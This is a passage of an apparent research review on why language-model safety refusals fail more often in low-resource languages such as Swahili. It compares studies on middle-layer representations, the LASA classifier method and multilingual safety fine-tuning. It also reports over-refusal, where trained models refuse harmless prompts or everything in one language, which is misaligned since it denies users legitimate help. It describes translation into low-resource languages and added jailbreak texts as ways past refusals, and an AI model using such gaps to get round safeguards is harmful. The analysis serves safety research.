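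They measured this with the silhouette score, a standard statistic for how well a grouping fits. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other points in its own group, and *b* is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If a Swahili question lies at an average distance of 2 from its translations and 8 from the nearest other question and its translations, its score for grouping by meaning is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. A negative score means the point is closer to another group than to its own. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over all points, once with the points grouped by language and once with them grouped by meaning.

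In the early layers, points group mainly by language. Grouping by meaning then strengthens, peaking in the middle of the model, and language dominates again near the end, where the model prepares output in a particular language. Yang and colleagues use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where grouping by meaning most exceeds grouping by language. It is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven models, it lies between about 43% and 68% of the way through. The pattern also held when the translations came from Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, instead of GPT-4o.

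The silhouette score shows that translations of a question lie close together in the middle layers. It doesn't show whether their shared location is neutral between languages or closest to English, or whether refusal depends on it. To examine harm in particular, Yang and colleagues plot the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. In the middle layers, harmful prompts in English and Swahili cluster together, and so do harmless ones. Such plots can distort distances, so their next step provides stronger evidence.

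### Reading harm in a language without safety data

Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to label requests harmful or harmless from the activation at the bottleneck layer. They left the model itself unchanged and trained the classifier on English, Chinese and Korean only. Then they tested it on Swahili, using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They measured each model's knowledge of Swahili with a Swahili translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

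The better a model did on Swahili MMLU, the more accurately the classifier recognized harm in Swahili, with smaller and smaller gains at the top. The team fitted this curve:

harm accuracy = *c* × (1 − *a* × e^(−*b* × MMLU accuracy))

Here *c* is the ceiling, *b* sets how quickly accuracy approaches it, and *a* sets how far below it accuracy starts. The fitted curve accounts for 98.8% of the variation between the models (*R*² = 0.988). Yang and colleagues conclude that once a model understands a language well enough, it needs almost nothing more to recognize harm in that language.

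The *R*² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and may be fitted to as few as six points, since the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5. The other fits, which cover Thai and the newer Qwen3 models, had an average *R*² of about 0.90. Larger models also tend to be better at everything, so the link may partly reflect model size rather than anything specific to Swahili. A more convincing test would compare languages within one model, or two models of the same size with different amounts of Swahili in pretraining.

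Independent evidence supports the broader finding that harm remains recognizable in languages the model handles less well. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested 23 languages and found that a classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests far better than chance in all of them, including several where the model rarely refused.

### Training in three languages and testing in ten

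Yang and colleagues turned the classifier into a safety method by training each model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier flags a request, before the model answers, the system adds a short English sentence stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse and reply safely in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

They compared this method, called LASA, with six established ways of training on examples of good and bad answers. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Every method used safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows the unsafe rates on MultiJail, in percent, before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after LASA.

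| Language | Safety data added? | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B LASA | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Korean | yes | 5 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Italian | no | 6 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | no | 5 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
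| Arabic | no | 8 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Thai | no | 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Javanese | no | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Bengali | no | 27 | 13 | 5 | 39 | 16 | 5 |
| Swahili | no | 56 | 51 | 13 | 46 | 38 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate in Swahili from 56% to 51%. LASA lowered it to 13%, while the other five methods left it between 44% and 57%. Supervised fine-tuning worked better in some other languages. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate in Thai from 17% to 2% without any Thai examples, and the model's rates in Italian, Vietnamese and Arabic also fell to 4% or less.

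Swahili accounts for most of LASA's advantage. Over the other nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's average unsafe rate is 2.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.3% after LASA. Llama-3.1-8B's average over the same nine languages is 1.0% after LASA and 1.7% after KTO, the closest competing method, which trains on answers marked as desirable or undesirable. On translated HarmBench prompts in Swahili, LASA cut Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate from 86% to 25%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 67%. In Bengali, both methods ended at 16%.

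The measurements are also least reliable in Swahili. GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a human check of 200 of them it was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% of the time in Swahili. That check seems to have covered about 20 answers per language, so the Swahili figure is rough. GPT-4o also had to label every answer "safe" or "unsafe", with no category for invalid answers. Several of the Swahili answers that the paper prints for Qwen2.5-7B, both before and after LASA, are close to nonsense in translation. Some of the 56% may therefore have been useless answers, and some of the improvement may be garbled text that counted as safe.

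The examples from Llama-3.1-8B read more coherently, so its results are a better guide. KTO reduced the model's Swahili rate from 46% to 19%, and LASA reduced it to 8%. LASA's advantage is still clear, but much smaller than in the Qwen comparison. Nearly all the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so small differences mean little. The paper also gives two Swahili rates for DPO, another competing method, on the same model, with 19% in one table and 29% in another.

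One control experiment strengthens the case for the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on other layers of Llama-3.1-8B, two near the input and two near the output, and LASA worked less well the further the layer was from the middle. With the final layer, the average unsafe rate over both sets of prompts was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% for the bottleneck layer and 4.4% for KTO alone. The written warning alone can't explain LASA's success, because the final-layer version had the same kind of warning.

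LASA was less effective when the middle layer did not already represent the harmful meaning. On prompts that only hinted at a harmful request through loosely related symbols, its unsafe rate was 11%, compared with 10% for supervised fine-tuning and 4% for ORPO, another competing method.

### Evidence about the cause

The supervised fine-tuning results tell us at least as much about the cause as LASA's do. Llama-3.1-8B improved a lot in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, which should not have happened if a model needed safety data in each language. Thai is a slightly doubtful example, because Meta officially supports it for the closely related Llama 3.3 and may have given Llama-3.1 some Thai safety training earlier. But Vietnamese and Arabic also improved, and Meta doesn't officially support either for Llama 3.3. If a model knows a language well, a lack of safety data in that language is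 evidently not enough to cause a large gap there.

The same results also show that safety data in a language helps make the model safer in that language. Llama-3.1-8B began with almost equal unsafe rates in Korean (37%) and Bengali (39%). After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 2% in Korean, which was in the safety data, and 16% in Bengali, which was not. The data explanation predicts this difference. So does mismatched generalization, if Llama-3.1-8B knows Bengali less well than Korean and refusal carries over less to languages the model knows less well.

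Swahili fits mismatched generalization best. Averaged across Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3% on MMLU and Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.3%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the models had some ability in these languages, and in Swahili refusal had clearly generalized less well than that ability. Javanese is harder to explain, since both models started with unsafe rates below 10% in that language. The models may have been too weak in Javanese to help with harmful requests, or its resemblance to Indonesian may have helped refusal carry over. The paper doesn't give separate MMLU scores for the three languages, so both explanations remain possible.

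LASA shows that a model can refuse in Swahili without any new Swahili safety data, and that its middle layers hold enough information to tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. It doesn't show why the original model failed to refuse. LASA adds a separate classifier and an explicit warning, which could make up for too little Swahili safety data just as well as for refusal that generalizes too narrowly. To identify the cause, researchers would have to find out whether the model's own refusals depend on the harm information in its middle layers, and where that dependence fails in Swahili.

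### Refusals of harmless requests

A classifier that labelled every Swahili request harmful would also bring the unsafe rate in Swahili close to zero. The April version of *LASA* reports no test of whether the trained models refuse harmless requests more often in any language. It reports general ability instead, measured on MMLU, MT-Bench (a test of open-ended conversation) and MGSM (a set of school mathematics problems). Average scores stayed the same or rose slightly. For Qwen2.5-7B outside English, for example, the average rose from 38.77 to 41.30. The trained models are therefore unlikely to be refusing everything, but these tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Yang and colleagues also left out ambiguous requests, which a harm classifier is most likely to get wrong.

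*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, shows that this is a practical concern. The models it tested refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, apparently because they reacted to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the sentence. They also gave more off-target answers to harmless prompts in African languages than in English. A safety method could make either problem worse without changing the unsafe rate.

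*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) did check for excessive refusals, but for a different method, which finds internal pathways that several languages share for safety and trains those. Its tests included XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and it reports that the training did not make the model refuse too much. So refusals can improve across languages without making a model overcautious, but no one has tested whether LASA's classifier avoids overcaution in Swahili.

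## Third explanation: other languages are processed through English

Yang and colleagues showed that translations of a question come close together in a model's middle layers, but did not show where they meet. According to the English-centred processing explanation, they meet near English, and refusal depends on how close a request comes to its English version. The idea comes from research on how models handle several languages, and most of that research did not involve harmful requests.

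### Reading words out of the middle layers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, the model turns its activation into a probability for every token that could come next. It multiplies the activation *h* by a table of numbers *U*, which has one row per token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

*z* = *U* × *h*

P(token *t*) = e^(*z* for *t*) / (sum of e^*z* over all tokens)

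Activations have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step to an activation from the middle of the model. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), at the Swiss university EPFL, used the logit lens on three sizes of Llama-2. They wrote prompts with only one obvious next word. In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), to translate. In the other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a definition. The team chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are each a single token, so they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at each layer.

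On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71. This happened even in German-to-Chinese translation, with no English in the prompt. Results for German, French and Russian were similar. The pattern was weaker in the repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

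Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 works with abstract concepts that are "biased toward English", because English dominated its training text, but they don't claim that it translates everything into English. On this account, the concept of a flower is closer to the word "flower" than to its Chinese equivalent, but it is neither word. They also measured how closely the activations line up with the directions that stand for tokens. The alignment was low in the middle layers and rose only when Chinese replaced English, so most of a middle-layer activation holds information that the logit lens can't show.

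The logit lens also turns every state into a word, so even a state that was neutral between languages would appear as a word in some language, quite possibly the one with the most training text. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that they studied mainly one family of models.

### Switching off neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger version of the idea in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* The group, from DAMO Academy and the National University of Singapore, included two MultiJail authors. The researchers decoded the activations at each layer into tokens and ran a language detector on them. For non-English questions, the tokens were mostly non-English near the input, mostly English in the middle, and non-English again near the output.

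One proposal is that a model works in three stages. The early layers convert the question towards English, the middle layers reason in English while drawing on knowledge from several languages, and the last layers convert the answer back into the question's language.

To test this, they looked for the parts of the model that each language depends on. They define a neuron as one row or column in a table of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron's importance for a text is how much the layer's output changes without it:

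importance = ‖ layer output without the neuron − layer output with it ‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two activations. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance passes a threshold for every document in a collection of web text in that language.

These neurons make up only about 0.13% of the total, but the models need them. When the team switched them off in Mistral, a small open model, its average score for summarizing French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian articles fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the score at 25.7.

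The team then switched off the neurons in one group of layers at a time. They did this for German, Chinese and Spanish, and each time tested reading comprehension in that language and in English. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent.

| Language-specific neurons switched off | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
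| None | 57.1 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| Early layers | 56.2 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| Middle layers | 53.2 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| Last layers | 56.4 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 52.8 |

The early-layer result is the best evidence for a conversion step. Without those neurons, the models lost seven or eight points in the other languages but only about one in English. So the models rely on those early-layer neurons much more for reading German or Chinese than for reading English.

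The size of this effect depends on how many layers the team counted as early, which they chose using the same test. They tried the first four, six and eight layers, and chose the number that lowered the Chinese score most while lowering the English score least. In Vicuna, switching off neurons in eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but doing so in six layers lowered it by only 0.4. The Chinese result is therefore partly a product of the selection. The team did not use the German and Spanish scores to make the choice, and in Mistral those scores still fell by 6.2 and 6.6 points.

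The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the drop in every language, including English, as a sign that the model relies on English in those layers. But they switched off neurons they had identified from German, Chinese and Spanish text. When they switched off the "Spanish" ones in Vicuna's middle layers, its English accuracy fell from 57.5% to 29.5%. The model evidently uses these neurons for English too, but it would also do so if the middle layers were neutral between languages. On school mathematics problems, switching off random middle-layer neurons lowered Mistral's English score by 6.8 points, almost as much as switching off the language-specific ones (7.8 points).

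*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in the opposite direction. The researchers used English prompts to find neurons for particular kinds of fact, then switched them off. Accuracy on those facts fell in nearly all the other languages they tested. They connect this with the theory that models translate into English, but the result is ambiguous in the same way, since switching off part of a neutral shared space would also lower accuracy in those languages.

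In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research Asia, used a different method to find language-specific neurons. They report that these neurons lie mainly in the layers nearest the input and output, leaving the middle layers least tied to any one language. These results support the broad outline of the three stages.

English also seems to predominate in the middle layers only because most of the training text is in English. Zhao and colleagues examined Chinese Llama, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on Chinese. When they decoded its middle layers, they found mostly Chinese, whatever the language of the question.

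### How refusal could depend on English

To explain the refusal gap, the theory also needs a claim about where a model learns to refuse. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Pretraining on mostly English text produces middle layers in which meanings lie closest to English.
2. Safety training on mostly English prompts links some of these middle-layer states to refusal.
3. When a user writes in Swahili, the early layers convert the request towards the state that its English translation would produce.
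4. If the converted state is close enough to the English one, the model refuses, even if it had no Swahili safety data. If it lands too far away, nothing sets off the refusal and the model may answer.

A simplified formula shows what "close enough" means here. Suppose an English request produces the state *h*, and the model refuses when a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, written *w* · *h*, is above a threshold *θ*. The Swahili version produces *h* + *e*, where *e* is the error in conversion. The model then refuses the Swahili request only if:

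*w* · *h* + *w* · *e* > *θ*

In an invented example, the English request scores 5 and the threshold for refusal is 3. If a conversion error lowers the score to 4, the model still refuses, but if it lowers the score to 2, the model doesn't. Errors in numbers that have no weight in the sum don't affect the score, however large they are. The model can therefore refuse a Swahili request whose state is far from the English one, and fail to refuse one whose state is quite close.

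The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the error damages refusal more than understanding. It needs this assumption because a model that lost the meaning could not give a harmful answer. The assumption could hold if a rough idea of the topic were enough for a useful answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. None of the experiments on word translation or reading comprehension tested whether this happens.

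These studies also tested the wrong languages for explaining the refusal gap, which is largest in low-resource languages. Wendler and colleagues studied Chinese, German, French and Russian, and Zhao and colleagues' switch-off experiments added Spanish. All of these are high-resource. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only Mistral's Swahili-specific neurons on 400 Swahili documents. The model's average score on four tasks rose from 15.1 to 16.9, but this doesn't show where Swahili requests arrive in the middle layers.

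This explanation is compatible with mismatched generalization and would explain how it happens: refusal carries over to a language to the extent that the model converts that language into English. It differs more from the data explanation, because it implies that better Swahili pretraining could strengthen refusals in Swahili without any Swahili safety data.

### Telling ChatGPT to think in English

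If English safety training works best on English-like states, then pushing a model towards English should make it safer in other languages. Wang and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT in the XSafety study by adding a short English instruction to think in English first and then answer in the user's language. They wanted the English safety training to take effect before the model wrote its answer.

They tested four languages on three kinds of XSafety item: insults, crime, and ethics. The table shows the unsafe rates, in percent.

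| Language | No added instruction | Told to think in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| French | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Japanese | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Average | 16.8 | 9.7 |

The average fell by 42%. The answers also came to resemble ChatGPT's English ones, for example by starting with an apology. Wang and colleagues take this resemblance as further support for their idea.

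But the instruction could have worked for other reasons. It put English text before every request and told ChatGPT that it was a helpful assistant. Either could bring the prompt closer to the examples in ChatGPT's safety training, regardless of what happened in its middle layers. The team compared the instruction only with giving no instruction. To show that English made the difference, they would also have needed to test other instructions, such as one to think in French or simply to think carefully. They also could not examine ChatGPT's internal processing, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

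ChatGPT was also the judge. When the team checked its judgments against human labels, it was least accurate in Russian of the eight languages, and the instruction seemed to help most in Russian. A fall from 13.0% to 2.7% is probably too large to come from judging errors alone, but its exact size is doubtful.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't fit well with a strong version of the explanation, in which ChatGPT already converts every request into English internally. If it did, an instruction to think in English should add little. The improvement makes more sense if the conversion is normally incomplete, or if the instruction added a step that the model doesn't usually take. Japanese improved by only 3.4 points. Perhaps ChatGPT converted Japanese less well even when told to, but the experiment didn't measure that.

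### Gradients from 28 questions

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) translated 365 harmful questions into eight languages and labelled models' answers by hand for *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, a study led from the University of Science and Technology of China. They also examined the internal processing of one small model, Vicuna-7B, as it handled harmful requests. Without any jailbreak text, Vicuna-7B's unsafe rate was 51.2% in English, 77.5% in Arabic and 92.1% in Swahili.

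They first examined which words in a question mattered most to the model. They deleted each word in turn and measured how much the model's loss changed, where the loss is a number for how badly its output fits the expected answer:

importance of a word = | loss with the full question − loss without the word |

Li and colleagues call the result attention, but it measures the effect of deleting words, not the attention weights the model computes. For one harmful question translated into several languages, importance was spread over many words when the model refused and concentrated on fewer when it answered. In their comparison of English prompts with and without jailbreak texts, the model instead refused when importance was concentrated on a few alarming words and answered when it was more spread out. Neither pattern is reliable with so few examples.

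Li and colleagues then chose 28 questions and computed gradients at the model's last layer for each question in all nine languages. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how small changes in the model would change its result. They reduced each of the 252 gradients to a point on a two-dimensional plot, where the points formed a tight cluster on the left and a looser area on the right. Swahili, Arabic and Russian had more points on the right, and English, Chinese and French had more on the left. They write that the first three languages have high unsafe rates and the other three have low ones, so a language's position may indicate how often attacks succeed.

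Languages with more unsafe answers lie further from English in the plot, which seems to fit the English-centred explanation. But Russian and Chinese fall on opposite sides of the plot despite having almost identical unsafe rates in the study, 54.0% and 54.5%, so something other than safety must separate them.

The last layer is also a poor place to look for a shared English-like space. According to Wendler and colleagues, a model has already switched to the output language by that layer, so languages should separate there even if they shared a space in the middle layers. If the model refuses in English but answers in Swahili, that difference alone could change the gradients. The separation on the plot may therefore result from the unsafe answers rather than cause them. To show that it causes them, researchers would have to move a Swahili request's internal state towards the English one and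 see whether the model began to refuse.

The study is also inconsistent about which languages are low-resource. Its dataset description calls Arabic medium-resource, Chinese low-resource and all the other languages high-resource, which would include Swahili, but its results section calls Swahili low-resource. Chinese is high-resource and Swahili low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs that the study says it follows, so the authors may have swapped the two labels. The labels affect the study's claims about resource levels but not the unsafe rates.

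### An English route or a neutral one

The middle layers could support refusal across languages in two ways. They could process requests through English, in which case the representation of a request in another language has to be close to that of its English version. Or they could use a language-neutral space, where all versions of a request, including the English one, share a representation of its meaning.

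Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the better case that models process other languages through English. They had four open models write whole sentences, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya, a model trained on 23 languages. In Llama-3.1 and Aya, it appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

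Schut and colleagues also changed the models' activations to see how the output changed. To push a model towards writing about love, for example, researchers can subtract its activation for "hate" from its activation for "love" and add the resulting vector while it writes. The team computed such vectors from sentences in five languages. English vectors generally worked best, and they beat French and Mandarin vectors even when the model was producing those languages. The team argues that if the space were neutral, vectors from all the languages should work about equally well. But English vectors might also work better just because the models represent English sentences with less noise, which would not require the space itself to be English.

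The main evidence for a neutral space comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They recorded a model's activations for a word such as "book" while it translated the word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then averaged the five sets and inserted the average into a prompt asking the model to translate a different word, "lemon", from French into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese for "book", with higher probability than when they inserted activations from a single language. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have garbled the concept. They got the same result with several other models, including Aya and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

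The experiment shows that a concept can be separated from the language of the prompt, but not that the shared concept is equally close to every language. If all five words produced the same English-like state, their average would be that state too, and the model would translate it just as well. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) takes a position between the two readings, proposing that languages share one space, which researchers can read through whichever language dominated pretraining. Wendler and colleagues' idea of concepts biased towards English is much the same, so the disagreement may be mainly about how strong the bias is.

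For refusal, the two readings lead to different predictions.

| Test | English route | Language-neutral space |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of safety data in English or another language the model knows well | English data improves refusals in more languages | Both improve refusals about equally widely |
| Changing activations to cause or prevent refusal | Vectors from English work best in every language | Vectors from any well-known language work about equally well |
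| A model pretrained mostly on Chinese | Chinese takes over the role of English, and Chinese safety data carries over best | The dominant language makes little difference |
| Moving a failed request's internal state | Moving it towards the English version restores refusal best | Moving it towards the average of several translations works at least as well |

Both readings predict weak refusals in any language that the early layers convert badly, so high unsafe rates in Swahili or Bengali are not evidence for one over the other. The most informative comparisons are between English and other languages the model understands well.

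## Does safety training in more languages close the gap?

In the MultiJail study, Deng and colleagues tested the data explanation by giving ChatGPT the safety examples it supposedly lacked. Their method, Self-Defence, starts with a few English examples of harmful and ordinary requests with good answers. ChatGPT writes more examples like them and translates the whole set into other languages, so the method needs very little human work. The team then fine-tunes ChatGPT on the result.

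The training set had only 500 pairs of requests and answers, 50 in English and the rest translations of those into the nine other MultiJail languages. In each language, 15 pairs were about harmful requests and 35 about ordinary ones. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English still fell from 10.19% to 3.95% on plain prompts, and from 80.92% to 60.00% on prompts with an English jailbreak text added.

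The team also varied the share of safety examples and tested each version on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests: XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and X-CSQA, which tests common sense. All figures are percentages.

| Share of safety examples | Safe answers, plain prompts | Safe answers, jailbreak text added | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy |
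|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.33 | 37.00 | 40.00 | 53.33 |
| 30 | 93.00 | 34.00 | 40.00 | 42.78 |
| 70 | 95.33 | 69.00 | 31.67 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 97.67 | 83.67 | 23.33 | 47.22 |

On plain prompts, the safety examples clearly helped, since training on ordinary pairs alone left the model less safe. But the improvement on jailbreak prompts probably had another cause. The original ChatGPT gave safe answers to 17.60% of those prompts outside English, and training with no safety examples raised this to 37.00%. Making 30% of the pairs safety examples, as in the main experiment, did not raise it further.

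General ability fell as the share of safety examples rose. The version trained only on safety examples scored 23.33% on XNLI, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused. Deng and colleagues suspect that their training answers had too little content, since most were just a refusal with a brief explanation.

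The experiment had no version with safety examples only in English, and every language in the test was also in the training data. It therefore can't show whether Bengali improved because of the Bengali examples or the other 135.

### Vicuna's perfect score in Swahili

Li and colleagues reported a much larger effect in Vicuna-7B. They took 100 English questions, half of which had drawn harmful answers, and added versions of them in the study's eight other languages. They kept Vicuna's safe answers and replaced the unsafe ones with refusals. After training on this data, the model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 51.2% to 0.7% in English, from 77.5% to 1.8% in Arabic and from 92.1% to 0.0% in Swahili. Chinese had the highest rate after training, at 7.1%, down from 54.5%.

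The training questions came from the same 365 that the team used for testing, and the paper doesn't say that the final test left them out. The reported rates suggest that it left out some questions. One harmful answer in 365 would be 0.3% and two would be 0.5%, but French, Portuguese and Russian are all at 0.4%. All nine rates fit a test of about 280 questions. If those came from the original 365, at least 15 of them were training questions.

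Blanket refusal might explain most of the improvement, whereas overlap can't. Swahili went from the worst language to the best, although Deng and colleagues had found that 53.33% of Vicuna's Swahili answers to MultiJail were invalid. A model that weak in Swahili probably didn't learn from 100 questions which Swahili requests are harmful. It could more easily have learned to refuse anything in Swahili, because every Swahili question in its training data came from the harmful set.

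The English result also suggests that the trained model refuses very broadly. The question set includes requests that many people would consider harmless, such as one for a legal strategy to win custody of a child, which is classed as forbidden legal advice. A model with an unsafe rate of 0.7% must decline nearly all of these. Li and colleagues asked the trained model some general questions and report that its answers were still accurate but shorter. They give no figures and don't say whether any of the questions were in Swahili.

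### A model built for Southeast Asia

SeaLLM-v2 received far more training in its languages than either of these models did. Three of the MultiJail authors helped to develop the SeaLLM family, whose languages include three from the benchmark. Deng and colleagues measured SeaLLM-v2's unsafe rates at 2.86% in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, all lower than ChatGPT's and GPT-4's. In Arabic and Bengali, which it wasn't built for, the rates were 18.73% and 26.03%.

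Deng and colleagues take this as proof that adding languages to safety tuning makes models safer in them. But SeaLLM-v2 was pretrained as well as fine-tuned in its three languages, which also made it better at using them. Only 1.90% of its Thai answers were invalid, far fewer than Llama2-chat's. The low unsafe rates could come from the safety examples, better Thai, or both. For comparison, SeaLLM-v2's unsafe rate was about the same in Italian (4.76%) as in Thai. Italian isn't one of its three languages but is easy for most models.

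### The same data in ten languages

*The Language Barrier*, by a team mostly from Johns Hopkins University, reports the experiment most needed to test the data explanation. The team started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training in any language. They translated HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between answers published by Anthropic, from English into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, so each language had the same examples.

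They then trained the model in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For reinforcement learning, they trained a reward model to score answers as human raters would, then trained the language model to earn high scores. They also trained versions on data in only one language. The table shows the harmful rate, in percent, for the base model, three versions with supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama-2-Chat.

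| Language | Base | English data only | Kamba data only | Data in all ten | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 43 | 79 | 52 | 30 |
| Chinese | 76 | 68 | 71 | 59 | 43 |
| Spanish | 79 | 73 | 78 | 54 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 68 | 78 | 60 | 35 |
| French | 70 | 76 | 68 | 62 | 34 |
| Mongolian | 83 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 64 |
| Kamba | 74 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 44 |
| Igbo | 82 | 80 | 83 | 70 | 69 |
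| Hausa | 89 | 85 | 87 | 69 | 49 |
| Urdu | 74 | 72 | 76 | 68 | 59 |

Before training, the high-resource and low-resource averages were three points apart, at 77.4% and 80.4%. Training on all ten languages lowered them to 57.4% and 70.6%, widening the gap to 13 points. Reinforcement learning lowered them less, to 66.0% and 78.0%. The paper reports larger reductions for the high-resource group because it subtracts from the wrong starting value. The team argues that if missing data were the cause, equal data should have produced equal safety. They attribute the difference to how little low-resource text was in Llama-2's pretraining data.

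The study's best example of safety training failing to close the gap is Kamba, a language of Kenya. Training in Kamba alone did not increase refusals in Kamba, and neither did training in all ten languages.

The other languages fit the team's conclusion less well. Training on data in all ten languages lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in Hausa and 12 in Igbo, but only 8 in French. The English-only version is a better baseline than the untrained model because it shows the effect of English data alone. Against that baseline, training in all ten languages lowered the average harmful rate by 12.5 points in the four other high-resource languages and by 9 points in the low-resource ones. Some of this improvement may come from having ten times as many examples. Still, the paper describes training in lower-resource languages as bringing "minimal improvement", which fits Kamba and the reinforcement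 learning results much better than it fits Hausa.

Reinforcement learning probably failed because the reward model was bad at judging answers. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. If it couldn't recognize safe answers in Igbo, it couldn't reward them. The team blames pretraining for this too, since they built the reward model from a Llama model. But they translated the training data with a fairly small open model, and errors in the Kamba or Igbo translations could also have contributed.

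Their direct test of multilingual pretraining doesn't show that it closes the gap. They applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama-2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

### How much depends on the measure

The harmful rate in *The Language Barrier* leaves out irrelevant answers altogether:

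harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + harmless answers)

In the low-resource languages, only 24.8% of the base model's answers were relevant, compared with 28.2% after fine-tuning on all ten languages. If the team used 100 prompts per language, each low-resource rate is based on about 28 relevant answers, so the differences between individual languages are imprecise.

Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives the usual unsafe rate. Averaged over the low-resource languages, it was about 20% both before and after fine-tuning. The model's relevant answers became safer, but more of its answers were relevant, and the two changes cancelled out. In high-resource languages, the unsafe rate fell from about 25% to 22%. For Llama-2-Chat, the same calculation gives a higher unsafe rate in high-resource languages (32%) than in low-resource ones (21%), reversing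 the gap.

The absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with other work. Llama-2-Chat's harmful rate in English was 30% in *The Language Barrier*, while Deng and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to 0.63% of MultiJail's English prompts. The two studies used different prompts and gave their judges different instructions. *The Language Barrier* counted any on-topic answer that engaged with the request as harmful. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging how safe any of them is.

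Differences in measurement explain only part of why Self-Defence helped so much more. ChatGPT already wrote coherent answers in all nine languages and refused almost every harmful request in English, so the new examples only had to extend its refusals to the other languages. Llama-2's base version had to learn to refuse from scratch, in several languages it could barely write. Extending refusals to more languages may take only fifteen good examples, while thousands of poorly translated ones may not be enough to teach a model to refuse in the first place.

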